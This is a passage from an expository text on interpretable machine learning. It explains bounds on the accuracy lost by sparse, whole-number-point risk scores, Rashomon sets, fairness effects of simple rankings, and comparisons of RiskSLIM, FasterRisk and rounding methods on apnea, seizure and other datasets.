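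The verbal rule for the apnea card, a simplified account that people wrote after training, agrees with the model for 22 of the 24 kinds of patient. We know that they disagree on the other two because the model is short enough to check. Finding similar gaps in a simple rule for the kernel SVM would require running the SVM on a huge number of possible patients.

An explanation can also predict a model's output correctly but be wrong about how the model produces it. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. On this view, ProPublica's model described a pattern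 in the scores, not how COMPAS calculates them. The pattern could still be unfair even if race is not an input.

Other explanations are accurate but give very little information. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look nearly the same. They show which parts of the image mattered but not why the network favored one label over the other.

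Rudin's argument about fidelity is stronger against explanations that stand in for the whole model than against narrow statements. A lender can verify the statement "With $1,000 less debt, the model would have approved this loan" by running the model again, and it can be exactly true without replacing the black box. It is incomplete, but it may be all a person needs. Lipton is more favorable to post-hoc methods for this reason. A system that supports a diagnosis by pointing to similar past patients can help a doctor even if it reveals nothing about how the model works, and it requires no loss of accuracy. Lipton also warns that explanations can be plausible but false, as when colleges attribute admissions decisions to "leadership" and the word disguises discrimination.

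Before a model is put to use, being able to read it can help its developers find errors in the data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors and false assumptions in the data, correcting them and fitting the models again. The most accurate models the team found were sparse. This is one researcher's account of one project, but it describes a benefit that comparisons on a fixed dataset cannot measure.

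Lipton worries mainly that people may give up accuracy for transparency. Doctors may trust a simple model sooner, but patients could be worse off in the long run if a more accurate one goes unused. Rudin proposes a policy meant to avoid that trade. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Under the stronger rule, the hospital could still choose the kernel SVM for apnea if its extra 2.9 percentage points were real.

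## What mathematics says about the accuracy lost

The apnea study could not show how much of the card's shortfall against ridge regression came from using few features and how much from whole-number points. With mathematics, we can impose one restriction at a time and separate its two opposing effects. A restricted model may be unable to match the real pattern, which raises its error no matter how much data we have. But it also has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data (overfitting), so its error on new cases tends to stay closer to its error on the training cases.

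Overfitting alone can make a flexible model much worse than a simple one. Suppose 70% of people with a certain feature have the outcome, and 30% of people without it. No model can have a test error below 30%, and the rule "predict yes for people with the feature" reaches that limit. A more flexible model might copy the outcome of the most similar past case, matching first on the feature and then on other, irrelevant details. It makes no errors on the training data, because each case is most similar to itself. On new cases it errs whenever the person's outcome differs from the copied one, which happens 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A kernel SVM with a very large γ behaves much like this, because only nearly identical cases influence its prediction.

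### What addition and sparsity can cost

Suppose an outcome occurs whenever a person has exactly one of two features, a pattern known as exclusive-or. The table lists the four possible combinations of features, which we assume are equally common. An additive score gives w₁ points for the first feature and w₂ for the second, adds a constant b, and predicts yes if the total is above zero.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Outcome | Total |
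|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | b |
| Yes | No | Yes | b + w₁ |
| No | Yes | Yes | b + w₂ |
| Yes | Yes | No | b + w₁ + w₂ |

The totals for the two people with the outcome add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the totals for the two without it. To get all four people right, the first sum would have to be positive and the second zero or less, which is impossible because they are equal. So no additive score can get more than three right, even with decimal weights or more data. Giving one point for each feature and predicting yes for any total above zero gets three right.

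The AUC is even worse, at exactly 0.5 whatever the points. If both features earn positive points, for example, the person with both has the highest total and the person with neither has the lowest, so each person with the outcome ranks above one person without it and below the other.

The small kernel SVM described earlier, with its four stored cases, classifies all four people correctly. A card would too if it gave one point for each feature and had a third line subtracting 2 points from anyone who has both. Such lines make a card harder to read, though, as in the longer foster-care score.

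With two yes-or-no features there are 16 possible classification rules, and an additive score can reproduce all of them except exclusive-or and its reverse. With three features it can reproduce 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536. These counts probably understate how well additive scores work in practice, because they weight every possible rule equally. Many real risk factors raise the risk for nearly everyone who has them, and an additive score can often approximate that well.

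Sparsity can reduce accuracy just as much. Suppose there are nine unrelated features, each present in half the population, and the outcome occurs in anyone who has at least five. A card with one point for each feature makes no mistakes. A card with only five of the features can do no better than predict yes for people who have three or more of them, which is wrong for 21.5% of people. But if the nine features were near-copies of one another, dropping four would barely reduce accuracy. The loss depends on how much the dropped features add to the ones that remain, so we can't give a general figure for it.

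### How large whole-number points have to be

The cost of whole-number points is easier to limit. Ustun and Rudin compare a linear classifier that has decimal coefficients, such as a linear SVM, with scores whose points are whole numbers from −Λ to Λ. They prove that at least one of these scores makes no more errors on the training data than the decimal model if

Λ > X_max√P / (2γ_min)

Here P is the number of features, and X_max is the length of the longest training case, where length means the square root of the sum of squared feature values. The margin of a case measures how far it lies from the threshold. It is the absolute value of the case's total under the decimal model, divided by the length of the coefficient vector, defined in the same way. γ_min is the smallest margin in the training data.

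Suppose a model has nine yes-or-no features, counting the constant as one that everyone has. The feature vector of someone with all nine has length √9, so X_max is 3. If the smallest margin is 0.1, Λ must exceed 3 × 3 / 0.2, which is 45.

Ustun and Rudin prove the theorem by scaling the decimal coefficients so that their vector has length 1, then rounding each to the nearest multiple of 1/Λ. Rounding changes each coefficient by at most 1/(2Λ), so it changes any person's scaled total by at most X_max√P/(2Λ). With Λ = 46, this limit is about 0.098, too small to move anyone across the threshold. With Λ = 5, it is 0.9, so the theorem guarantees nothing and does not by itself justify single-digit points.

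Small points may still work, because the theorem allows for the worst case, in which every rounding error pushes a person's total in the same direction. For example, a rule that flags anyone with a CHADS2 score of 2 or more can be written with points of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a constant of −1.5. If the data include a patient with all five conditions and others who score 1 or 2, the formula requires Λ to be at least 20. But doubling these numbers gives points of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4 and a constant of −3, which make the same predictions with no number larger than 4.

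A second version allows a few extra errors. If we replace γ_min with the k-th smallest margin, and X_max with the greatest length among the cases farther from the threshold, the whole-number score makes at most k − 1 more errors than the decimal model. Suppose that in the nine-feature example we have 1,000 cases, and the 21st smallest margin is 0.5. Points up to 10 are then large enough to guarantee at most 20 extra errors, which would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points. The accuracy that could be lost by using small points therefore depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold.

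Using fewer features also makes small points easier to justify. For yes-or-no features, X_max is at most √P, so the right-hand side is at most P/(2γ_min). With a smallest margin of 0.1, this bound is 150 for 30 features and 25 for five. Rounding keeps zero coefficients at zero, so a sparse decimal model stays sparse. But the theorem does not limit the accuracy lost in going from 30 features to five.

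It also covers only yes-or-no predictions, but a risk score needs accurate probabilities as well. For probabilities, Liu and colleagues prove a separate limit on the loss that rounding adds in their method, FasterRisk.

### How far the error can rise on new cases

A scoring system with a limited range of points comes from a finite list of possible scores, which restricts how badly it can overfit. Ustun and Rudin use a standard result for finite lists. If L is the set of all allowed lists of points, |L| is the number of them, and N is the number of training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ every score in the set satisfies

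true error ≤ training error + √((ln|L| − ln δ) / (2N))

For a single score fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). Adding this bound over all |L| scores shows that the chance of any of them having such a gap is at most |L|e^(−2Nε²). If we set this total equal to δ and solve for ε, we get the formula. The formula assumes that the training cases are drawn independently from the population where the score will be used, so it does not cover a decline in parole violations like the one Hakeem found.

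With ten integer coefficients, each from −10 to 10, there are 21^10 possible scores, or about 17 trillion. At 95% confidence, a score's true error exceeds its training error by at most 12.9 percentage points with 1,000 training cases and 4.1 with 10,000. If a score misclassified 20% of 1,000 training cases, we could be 95% confident that its true error was no more than 32.9%.

That is too loose to settle a choice between models that differ by two or three points. Testing one finished score on 1,000 new cases gives a tighter limit of 3.9 points, by the same formula with |L| = 1. The formula also makes differences between kinds of models look larger than they are. Models with ten decimal coefficients stored as 32-bit numbers form a finite set, so the formula applies to them too, and for 1,000 cases it gives a limit of 33.5 points. The limits for both kinds of model are only ceilings, and the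 actual gaps may be small and nearly equal, so decimal models don't necessarily overfit more than twice as much as integer ones.

The formula is more useful for showing which restrictions matter most. Narrowing the coefficient range from ±10 to ±5 lowers the limit for 1,000 cases only from 12.9 to 11.6 points. Sparsity does more when there are many features to choose from, and Ustun and Rudin give a version of the formula that counts only sparse scores. For the apnea data, with 33 features, a constant and 1,922 patients, the limit is 16.6 points if a score can use every feature and 9.3 if it can use only five. They also tighten the limit by counting points of 1, 1 and 2 as the same score as 2, 2 and 4. Such duplicates make up about 0.2% of the total in the ten-coefficient example, so removing them hardly changes the limit.

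### When a good simple model is likely to exist

A low bound on overfitting is of little use if every simple model is inaccurate, so we also need a reason to expect an accurate one. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) look for such a reason in the number of models that fit the data almost equally well.

Semenova and her co-authors define the *Rashomon set* as all models of a given kind whose training error is within a chosen margin θ of the lowest achievable. Leo Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all models of that kind that belong to the set. Some of these models make identical predictions. For example, the apnea card makes the same predictions whether it subtracts 5 or 6 points for being female. Semenova and her co-authors therefore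 also define a version of the ratio that counts such models once.

Semenova and colleagues consider a large class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as the scoring systems within the class of all linear models. They first show that if at least one scoring system has a true error within γ of the best linear model's, then the best scoring system on the training data will look nearly as good. With 1,000 cases, a best linear model with an error of 20% and a γ of 1 percentage point, its training error would be at most 24.9% with 95% probability. But this result assumes that a good scoring system exists, which is most of what we want to know. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because it depends on true errors.

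They then ask when such a model is likely to exist. Their example, which they call artificial, treats the simple models as a random sample of the large class, though scoring systems are not a random sample of linear models. Under that assumption, the answer depends on the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of models in the large class that are good. In a class of 100,000 models of which 1% are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes a sample of 5,156.

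A further theorem replaces random sampling with two conditions: every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models. Exclusive-or fails the first condition because no additive score comes close to the right answer. A loss that counts errors generally fails the second, because a tiny change in a total near the threshold can flip a prediction.

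Semenova and colleagues tested the idea by running five algorithms on 38 public datasets: logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and kernel SVMs. To estimate the Rashomon ratio, they sampled 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each training fold and counted a tree as good if its error was within 5 percentage points of the lowest. Wherever the ratio was large, the five algorithms performed within about 5% of one another and did about as well on test data as in training. Even a large ratio was only about 10^−37 percent of trees, compared with 10^−40 percent or less for a small one.

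On some datasets, however, the algorithms performed similarly even though the ratio was small, perhaps partly because the ratio is hard to measure. Similar results from several algorithms therefore suggest, but do not prove, that many good models exist. The paper suggests running standard algorithms first, because they are quick, and starting the slower search for an interpretable model if they perform similarly.

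This is sensible advice, but the experiments are weak evidence about scoring systems. None of the five algorithms produces a scoring system, and the simplest two were logistic regression with decimal coefficients and single decision trees. The 5% difference allowed between "similar" models is also larger than the 2.9-point gap between the apnea card and the kernel SVM, so two models could count as similar while differing by an amount that matters to a hospital.

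### Why noisy outcomes favor simple models

Rashomon ratios often seem to be large for data about people, such as medical or criminal records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise in the outcomes is a main reason. Whether a released prisoner commits another crime depends partly on events no one can foresee, such as finding a job. The paper cites estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

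The argument has four steps. First, noise increases the variance of a model's errors. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, flipping 20% of the outcomes at random raises its error to 26% and the variance from 0.09 to about 0.19. Second, a higher variance allows a larger gap between training and test error. In this example, the main term of the bound grows by 46%. Third, an analyst who notices the gap in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so at least one of them is more likely to be even simpler.

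The researchers observed the third step by adding noise to four datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree. As the noise increased, the best depth fell, and so did the best number of boosted trees. For the fourth step, they prove that shallower trees have a higher Rashomon ratio under certain assumptions, for example that some features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. They also measured the ratio on 19 datasets, and it fell as trees grew deeper or linear models used more features.

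But a higher ratio in a simpler class doesn't mean that the class contains more good models, because the ratio can rise just because there are far fewer bad ones. To conclude that an even simpler good model probably exists, we again have to treat such models as if they were scattered at random among the rest. A separate experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the class fixed. On 12 datasets, the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes and counted all the good decision trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose as more outcomes were flipped.

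Random noise in the outcomes narrows the accuracy gap between models. If we flip a share ρ of outcomes at random, a model's error changes from e to ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. For exclusive-or without noise, the additive score is 25 percentage points less accurate than the perfect rule. The gap falls to 15 points if we flip 20% of outcomes and to 5 if we flip 40%. As noise increases, more models come within a fixed margin of the best model's accuracy, and the risk of overfitting grows.

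The same arithmetic limits the argument, because random flips reduce a better model's advantage but do not remove it unless the outcome is pure chance. With enough data, overfitting fades and the remaining advantage matters. The paper concludes that black boxes are unlikely to be more accurate in noisy fields such as criminal justice and health care, but this goes further than its theorems, which do not compare scoring systems with black boxes. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

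How much of an outcome is noise also depends on which inputs a model uses. An outcome that looks random given only the five items on a scoring card may be partly predictable from 500 measurements. In that case a black box gains accuracy from the extra inputs, and the randomness left by the card's five items is no reason to expect the two models to be equally accurate.

Rudin welcomes having many good models to choose from, and FasterRisk returns a pool of nearly equally good scores for this purpose. But these models can give the same person different predictions. The 2023 paper bounds the average disagreement between pairs of good models that make different predictions. With θ at 1 percentage point, the bound is about 13% of cases if the best model has an error of 5%, and about 45% if its error is 30%. When outcomes are noisy, choosing between models with almost the same overall accuracy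 may therefore change the prediction for many people.

### Simple scores and disadvantaged groups

Even a small loss of accuracy may fall mostly on one group. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study this in a model of admissions, where a decision-maker ranks applicants and accepts a certain number from the top. They judge a ranking by the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from a disadvantaged group. They prove that any simple ranking has a more complex alternative that is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number.

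One of their examples is a college that stops reading essays. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| Applicant | Chance of success | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed test, strong essay | 90% | 40 | 10 |
| Passed test only | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Strong essay only | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The chance of success depends only on the test and essay, not on the group, but fewer disadvantaged applicants have the best combinations of the two. The next table compares four ways of filling 50 places. Ties are broken at random, so the figures are averages.

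| Ranking | Average chance of success | Share disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| Test only, after first admitting disadvantaged applicants with a pass and a strong essay | 76.7% | 37.8% |
| Test and essay | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| Test and group | 77.1% | 0% |

The second ranking beats the first on both measures, as the theorem guarantees, but it uses essays from only one group, which may be illegal in some settings. The third ranking is the most accurate, but fewer disadvantaged applicants get in under it than under the test alone. So the theorem does not mean that replacing a simple score with the most accurate model will help the disadvantaged group.

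The last row illustrates a second theorem. If the college knows both the test result and the essay, knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict success. If it ignores essays, 77.1% of advantaged applicants who passed the test would succeed, compared with 70% of disadvantaged ones. A college that cares only about success now has a reason to discriminate, and if it does, all 50 places go to the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial disparities in callbacks grew after employers could no longer legally ask job applicants about criminal records.

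The theorems depend on several conditions. Group membership must make no difference once we know all the features. The ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people must rise with every step up in quality, as it does in the example, where it goes from 0.25 to 4. There must be no coincidental ties between averages. Finally, the ranking must lump together some people whose true quality differs and order the resulting sets by their average quality.

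The basic form of the main theorem covers rankings that sort people by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a decision tree does. A point score can also lump people together by giving different combinations of features the same total. A more general version of the theorem covers this case too, and applies to any score that ignores group membership, provided that higher totals go with higher average quality and the other conditions hold.

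Suppose the college gives 1 point for the test and 1 for the essay. Applicants with only a pass and applicants with only a strong essay then tie on 1 point, although their chances of success differ. The 70 applicants admitted on this score have an average chance of success of 80%, and 28.6% of them are disadvantaged. If the college puts disadvantaged applicants who passed the test ahead of the others on 1 point, the figures rise to 81.4% and 42.9%. But if it gives 4 points for the test and 3 for the essay, each combination has its own total, so the theorem does not apply. The chance of success is then exactly 20% plus 10 percentage points for every point. Adding whole-number points therefore causes the problem only when the score omits features or gives different combinations the same total.

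Most sparse scores omit something relevant, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's objection probably applies to many of them where the other conditions hold. It is hard to know how often those conditions hold, because checking would require knowing everyone's true risk. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement, and in some cases the proof moves only a tiny fraction of one kind of applicant.

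## How points are fitted to data, and what rounding and sparsity each cost

The theorems in the previous section limit how much accuracy a model can lose by using whole-number points, but the limits are loose, so we need experiments to measure the actual loss. Every model compared in this section adds up separate contributions from its features. Differences in accuracy therefore come from the number of features, the whole-number points, or how researchers chose both, not from restricting a model to addition.

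### Equal points and rounded regression

The simplest way to set points is to give every feature the same size of weight. These *unit weights* are +1 for a feature that raises the risk and −1 for one that lowers it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, is a well-known defense of them from 1979. "Improper" means that the weights are not the ones that fit the data best. According to Ustun and Rudin, unit weights remain common in medicine and criminal justice, often because developers know of studies in which they did surprisingly well. The TIMI score, which predicts death and other events in patients with unstable angina and some heart attacks, uses unit weights. Its developers started with 12 yes-or-no features, dropped the weak ones in two rounds of significance tests, and counted how many of the rest a patient had.

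In an example from Liu and colleagues, a regression gives six features the coefficients 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, giving one point to each of the top three produces totals that correlate at 0.93 with the full model's. Giving one point to all six lowers the correlation to 0.83, because the weakest features then count as much as the strongest. Adding features can therefore make a unit-weighted score worse, and Ustun and Rudin saw this on two of their six datasets.

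Another method keeps some of the differences between coefficients. Jongbin Jung and colleagues call it "select-regress-round" in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. An analyst selects a few features, fits a regression to them, rescales the coefficients so that the largest equals a chosen maximum, and rounds them to integers. With a maximum of 5, the six coefficients above become 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

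Without rescaling, the coefficients round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The last three features drop out of the score, although together they multiply the odds of the outcome by 2.3. The first feature, which multiplies the odds by 4.3, gets the same number of points as the third, which multiplies them by 2.3. Liu and colleagues add that the coefficients may be poor even before rounding. If they come from the lasso, the penalty that removes weak features also shrinks the coefficients of the features it keeps, so a very sparse lasso model fits the data worse than it could.

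Rescaling keeps all six features in roughly the right proportions, so people stay in nearly the same order and the AUC barely changes, but it can make the predicted risks far too extreme. With the logistic formula used for the arrest score in the first section, each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so five points for the first feature would multiply them by 148 instead of 4.3.

### Searching for whole-number points directly

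SLIM never rounds, because it considers only whole-number points from the start. Ustun and Rudin designed it to find the points that minimize

share of training cases misclassified + C₀ × number of features + ε × sum of the sizes of the points

within a range such as −10 to 10. The number C₀ is the most training accuracy that SLIM will give up to drop one feature. With 1,000 cases and C₀ = 0.005, SLIM drops a feature if that adds fewer than five errors and keeps it if that adds more than five. If C₀ is smaller than 1 divided by the number of cases times the number of features, dropping every feature would save less than the cost of one error. SLIM then never trades accuracy for sparsity, and the analyst can set a firm limit on features instead, such as the five allowed in the sleep apnea study.

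The last term only breaks ties between cards that are otherwise equally good, such as a card and its double, by making SLIM use the smaller numbers. With 1,000 cases, C₀ = 0.005 and ten coefficients of up to 10 points, ε must be below 0.00001 so that the term affects nothing else.

The lasso's penalty grows with the size of a coefficient, whereas the C₀ penalty is the same for a feature worth 1 point as for one worth 10, so it does not shrink the points of useful features. SLIM also counts every mistake equally, however far the total is from the threshold, so a few outliers can't distort the points much. But SLIM is fitted only to put people on the right side of one threshold, so it gives no probabilities, and its totals may rank people poorly.

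RiskSLIM is the version for risk scores. Ustun and Rudin replaced the share of errors with the logistic loss, so that RiskSLIM minimizes

average of ln(1 + e^(−y × total)) + C₀ × number of features

where y is +1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for those who did not, and the total includes a constant. For each person, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. It is 0.11 if p was 90%, 0.69 if p was 50% and 2.30 if p was 10%, so confident mistakes cost the most. C₀ now measures how much of this loss RiskSLIM will accept to drop a feature. A low logistic loss usually means both good ranking and good calibration, although the theory guarantees calibration only if real risks follow the logistic curve.

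Trying every card would take too long. With 48 features, at most five per card, and points from −5 to 5, there are about 171 billion cards with exactly five features, before choosing the constant. RiskSLIM's software splits the cards into groups, calculates a lower bound on the loss within each group, and discards any group that cannot contain a better card than the best found so far. The bounds come from planes that touch the bowl-shaped loss function from below, which are much quicker to compute with than the function itself.

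At any moment, the software can report the *optimality gap*, which is the difference between the best card's result so far and the lowest result still possible, as a share of the best card's result. A gap of zero proves that no allowed card fits the training data better. If such a card still fits badly, the restrictions must be too tight, whereas a rounded regression may fit badly just because it was rounded carelessly.

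### Six tests with at most five features

Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with rounding methods on six public datasets of 961 to 41,188 cases. Every method could use at most five features, with points from −5 to 5. The rounding methods began with the best of 1,100 penalized logistic regressions that met the limit on features. Ustun and Rudin devised the "polished pool" method in the table, which rounds all 1,100 regressions, improves each scorecard by repeatedly changing whichever single point lowers the loss most, and picks the best scorecard. Each cell gives the AUC and the calibration error from five-fold cross-validation.

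| Outcome predicted | Plain rounding | Rescaled rounding | Unit weights | Polished pool | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.787, 10.5% | 0.813, 19.5% | 0.814, 25.4% | 0.854, 3.1% | 0.854, 2.6% |
| Breast cancer (mammograms) | 0.832, 10.5% | 0.846, 16.2% | 0.842, 8.5% | 0.841, 7.1% | 0.843, 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.890, 22.1% | 0.951, 8.0% | 0.969, 19.9% | 0.986, 4.6% | 0.989, 1.8% |
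| Arrest after release from prison | 0.555, 7.3% | 0.692, 24.2% | 0.698, 21.8% | 0.676, 1.4% | 0.699, 2.4% |
| Spam email | 0.620, 15.0% | 0.875, 29.5% | 0.861, 33.4% | 0.913, 16.3% | 0.928, 11.7% |
| New bank account after a marketing call | 0.574, 2.6% | 0.700, 11.2% | 0.715, 6.2% | 0.760, 1.3% | 0.760, 1.3% |

Ustun and Rudin seem to give half credit for ties when they calculate AUC, although their printed formula gives none. They report an AUC of exactly 0.500 for a model that gives everyone the same score, while the printed formula would give zero. Their results are therefore fair to cards with few possible totals, which produce many ties.

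Plain rounding had the worst AUC in all six tests, mainly because it removed features. On the full marketing data it removed every feature, so the card gave all customers the same risk of 11.9%. This made it useless for telling customers apart, but because 11.3% of them opened an account, its calibration error on the training data was only 0.6%, the lowest of any method.

On the arrest data, unit weights had almost the same AUC as RiskSLIM (0.698 against 0.699) but a much higher calibration error (21.8% against 2.4%). RiskSLIM's final card for these data also uses only points of 1 and −1, so the difference in calibration must come from the features or the constant. The constant is probably the main cause, because changing it shifts every predicted risk but leaves the ranking, and so the AUC, the same. If the constant is too high by 1, a person whose predicted risk should be 50% gets 73%.

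RiskSLIM's final card for the marketing data also uses only points of 1 and −1, and its mammogram card has only one 2-point item. So on three of the six datasets, RiskSLIM produced equal or nearly equal points, although it could have used any points up to 5. Unit weighting still had a much lower AUC than RiskSLIM on the marketing data (0.715 against 0.760), but its final card had three features and RiskSLIM's had five. Here too, the choice of features seems to have mattered more than the size of the points.

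The strongest evidence for unequal points comes from the spam dataset, where unit weights had an AUC of 0.861 and RiskSLIM had 0.928. The features are word and character frequencies rather than yes-or-no facts, and RiskSLIM gave them points of 5, 4, 2, −2 and −5. But users have to multiply each frequency by its points, which removes much of the ease of using a scoring system. RiskSLIM's calibration error was also high, at 11.7%.

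For mammograms, rescaled rounding had a slightly higher AUC than RiskSLIM (0.846 against 0.843), but with 961 patients the difference could easily be due to chance. Rescaled rounding's calibration error was more than three times RiskSLIM's (16.2% against 5.0%).

A developer can repair some of this damage without changing the points. The formula can be replaced with a table of the frequencies observed at each total, as Burgess did. Ustun and Rudin tried Platt scaling, which fits a new logistic curve to the totals. It improved the calibration of scores made by plain and rescaled rounding, but it could not restore features that rounding had removed or correct scores in which people with higher totals had lower observed risks. A high calibration error is a serious fault in a finished card, but it can overstate how much accuracy must be lost by using whole-number points, because part of the error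 can be repaired.

Comparing the polished pool with RiskSLIM shows how much of RiskSLIM's advantage depends on exact optimization. The pool's AUC was within 0.003 of RiskSLIM's on four datasets, and 0.015 and 0.023 lower on the other two. Most of the pool's gain in AUC over plain rounding came from having many regressions to choose from. When Ustun and Rudin rounded all 1,100 and picked the best card without improving its points, the AUC was within 0.009 of the polished pool's on every dataset. Improving the points did more for calibration, for example cutting the calibration error on the mushroom data from 12.6% to 4.6%. RiskSLIM ran for at most 20 minutes per problem and proved its card optimal only for mammograms and mushrooms. On the income data, the pool's final card had a lower training loss than RiskSLIM's, 0.383 against 0.385, so RiskSLIM had not found the best card when it stopped.

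### What a short list of features cost in intensive care

To find how much sparsity alone reduces accuracy, we need a model with decimal coefficients and no limit on features. Ustun and Rudin give detailed results for one in their work with Massachusetts General Hospital on predicting seizures. The data had 87 features and came from 5,427 recordings of brain activity in intensive-care patients at 41 hospitals. In 12.5% of cases, the patient had a seizure in the next 24 hours.

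The hospital first used RiskSLIM to build a card with six features, then asked for a shorter one that would be quicker to fill in. The new card could have at most four features and had to meet extra conditions, such as using no more than two cut-offs for the frequency of any one brain-wave pattern. The table compares these cards with penalized logistic regression and with rounded versions of it. For the regressions, the feature count is for the final model.

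| Model | Features | Points | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no limit on features | 26 | Decimal | 0.845 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM, first card | 6 | Whole | 0.819 | 2.7% |
| RiskSLIM, at most five features | 5 | Whole | 0.816 | 3.4% |
| RiskSLIM, at most four features | 4 | Whole | 0.801 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression, at most four features | 4 | Decimal | 0.742 | 4.4% |
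| The same method with plain rounding | 2 | Whole | 0.743 | 7.0% |
| The same method with rescaled rounding | 4 | Whole | 0.761 | 12.4% |
| The same method with unit weights | 4 | Whole | 0.759 | 24.6% |

In the last four rows, none of the three methods of converting decimals to whole numbers lowered the AUC, and two raised it slightly. This may be luck, since the decimal model's AUC ranged from 0.712 to 0.774 across folds. Calibration got worse each time, but crude rounding was the cause. RiskSLIM's four-feature card also has whole-number points, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the unrestricted regression's.

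Sparsity reduced accuracy more clearly. The AUC fell from 0.845 with 26 features to 0.801 with four, and the ranges across folds, 0.829 to 0.870 and 0.758 to 0.841, barely overlap. This drop of 0.044 isn't due to sparsity alone, because it includes any effect of whole-number points and the hospital's extra conditions. With six features, the drop was only 0.026. In the apnea study, where the five-feature card also fell short of ridge regression, we could not tell which restriction was responsible. These results make the limit on features the more likely explanation there too, although they come from different patients.

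An analyst who relied on ordinary regression would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy a short card loses. Limited to four features, penalized logistic regression had an AUC of 0.742, a drop of 0.103. RiskSLIM reached 0.801 under more restrictions, so more than half of that drop was avoidable. The avoidable loss came from how the regression selected its four features and shrank their coefficients.

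The signs of the coefficients in the 26-feature regression also had to match what doctors knew about the direction of each effect. Without that condition the regression's AUC was 0.844, so the condition did not reduce AUC. The hospital preferred four features to five because the fifth could have required doctors to check more brain-wave patterns, and they did not think a gain of 0.015 in AUC was worth the time.

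### Choosing a scale before rounding

RiskSLIM has a restriction that is easy to miss. Its formula fixes the value of a point, so each one multiplies the odds by 2.7. An effect that multiplies the odds by 4.3 has to become 1 point, which is too little, or 2 points, which multiply them by 7.4. FasterRisk, the method of Liu and colleagues, removes this restriction by dividing the total by a number m:

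risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/m))

Only the lookup table changes; the user still adds whole numbers and looks up the total. Dividing the points 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 from the earlier example by m = 3.45 gives coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.87, 0.58, 0.29 and 0.29, close to the original decimals.

FasterRisk first searches for a good sparse model with decimal coefficients. It uses beam search, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best models at each size. This way, a feature that looks only moderately useful alone can stay in the search until it is combined with features that make it more useful. The method assumes that a good five-feature model contains a good four-feature model, which is often but not always true. It keeps each coefficient between −5 and 5 but has no penalty that shrinks them.

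Next, it builds a pool of alternatives by swapping one feature at a time for another and refitting the coefficients. By default, a model enters the pool if its loss is within 30% of the best model's. This margin is wide, so some models in the pool may be noticeably worse than the best one.

In the last step, FasterRisk turns each model into a scorecard. It multiplies the coefficients by each of 20 values of m, from 1 up to the value that makes the largest coefficient equal to 5, and then rounds them one at a time. Each time, it chooses which coefficient to round, and whether to round it up or down, to minimize an upper bound on the added loss, so later choices can compensate for earlier ones. FasterRisk keeps the rounded version with the lowest loss.

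Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of rounding raises the total logistic loss over n cases by at most

√( n Σᵢ Σⱼ (lᵢxᵢⱼ)² uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) )

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j for case i, and uⱼ is how far coefficient j lies above the whole number below it. The number lᵢ, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the loss for case i can change with its total. The term uⱼ(1 − uⱼ) is zero for a whole coefficient and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for one halfway between two whole numbers. It is the average squared rounding error if we round each coefficient up with probability uⱼ and down otherwise. Choosing the better direction each time cannot do worse than this average.

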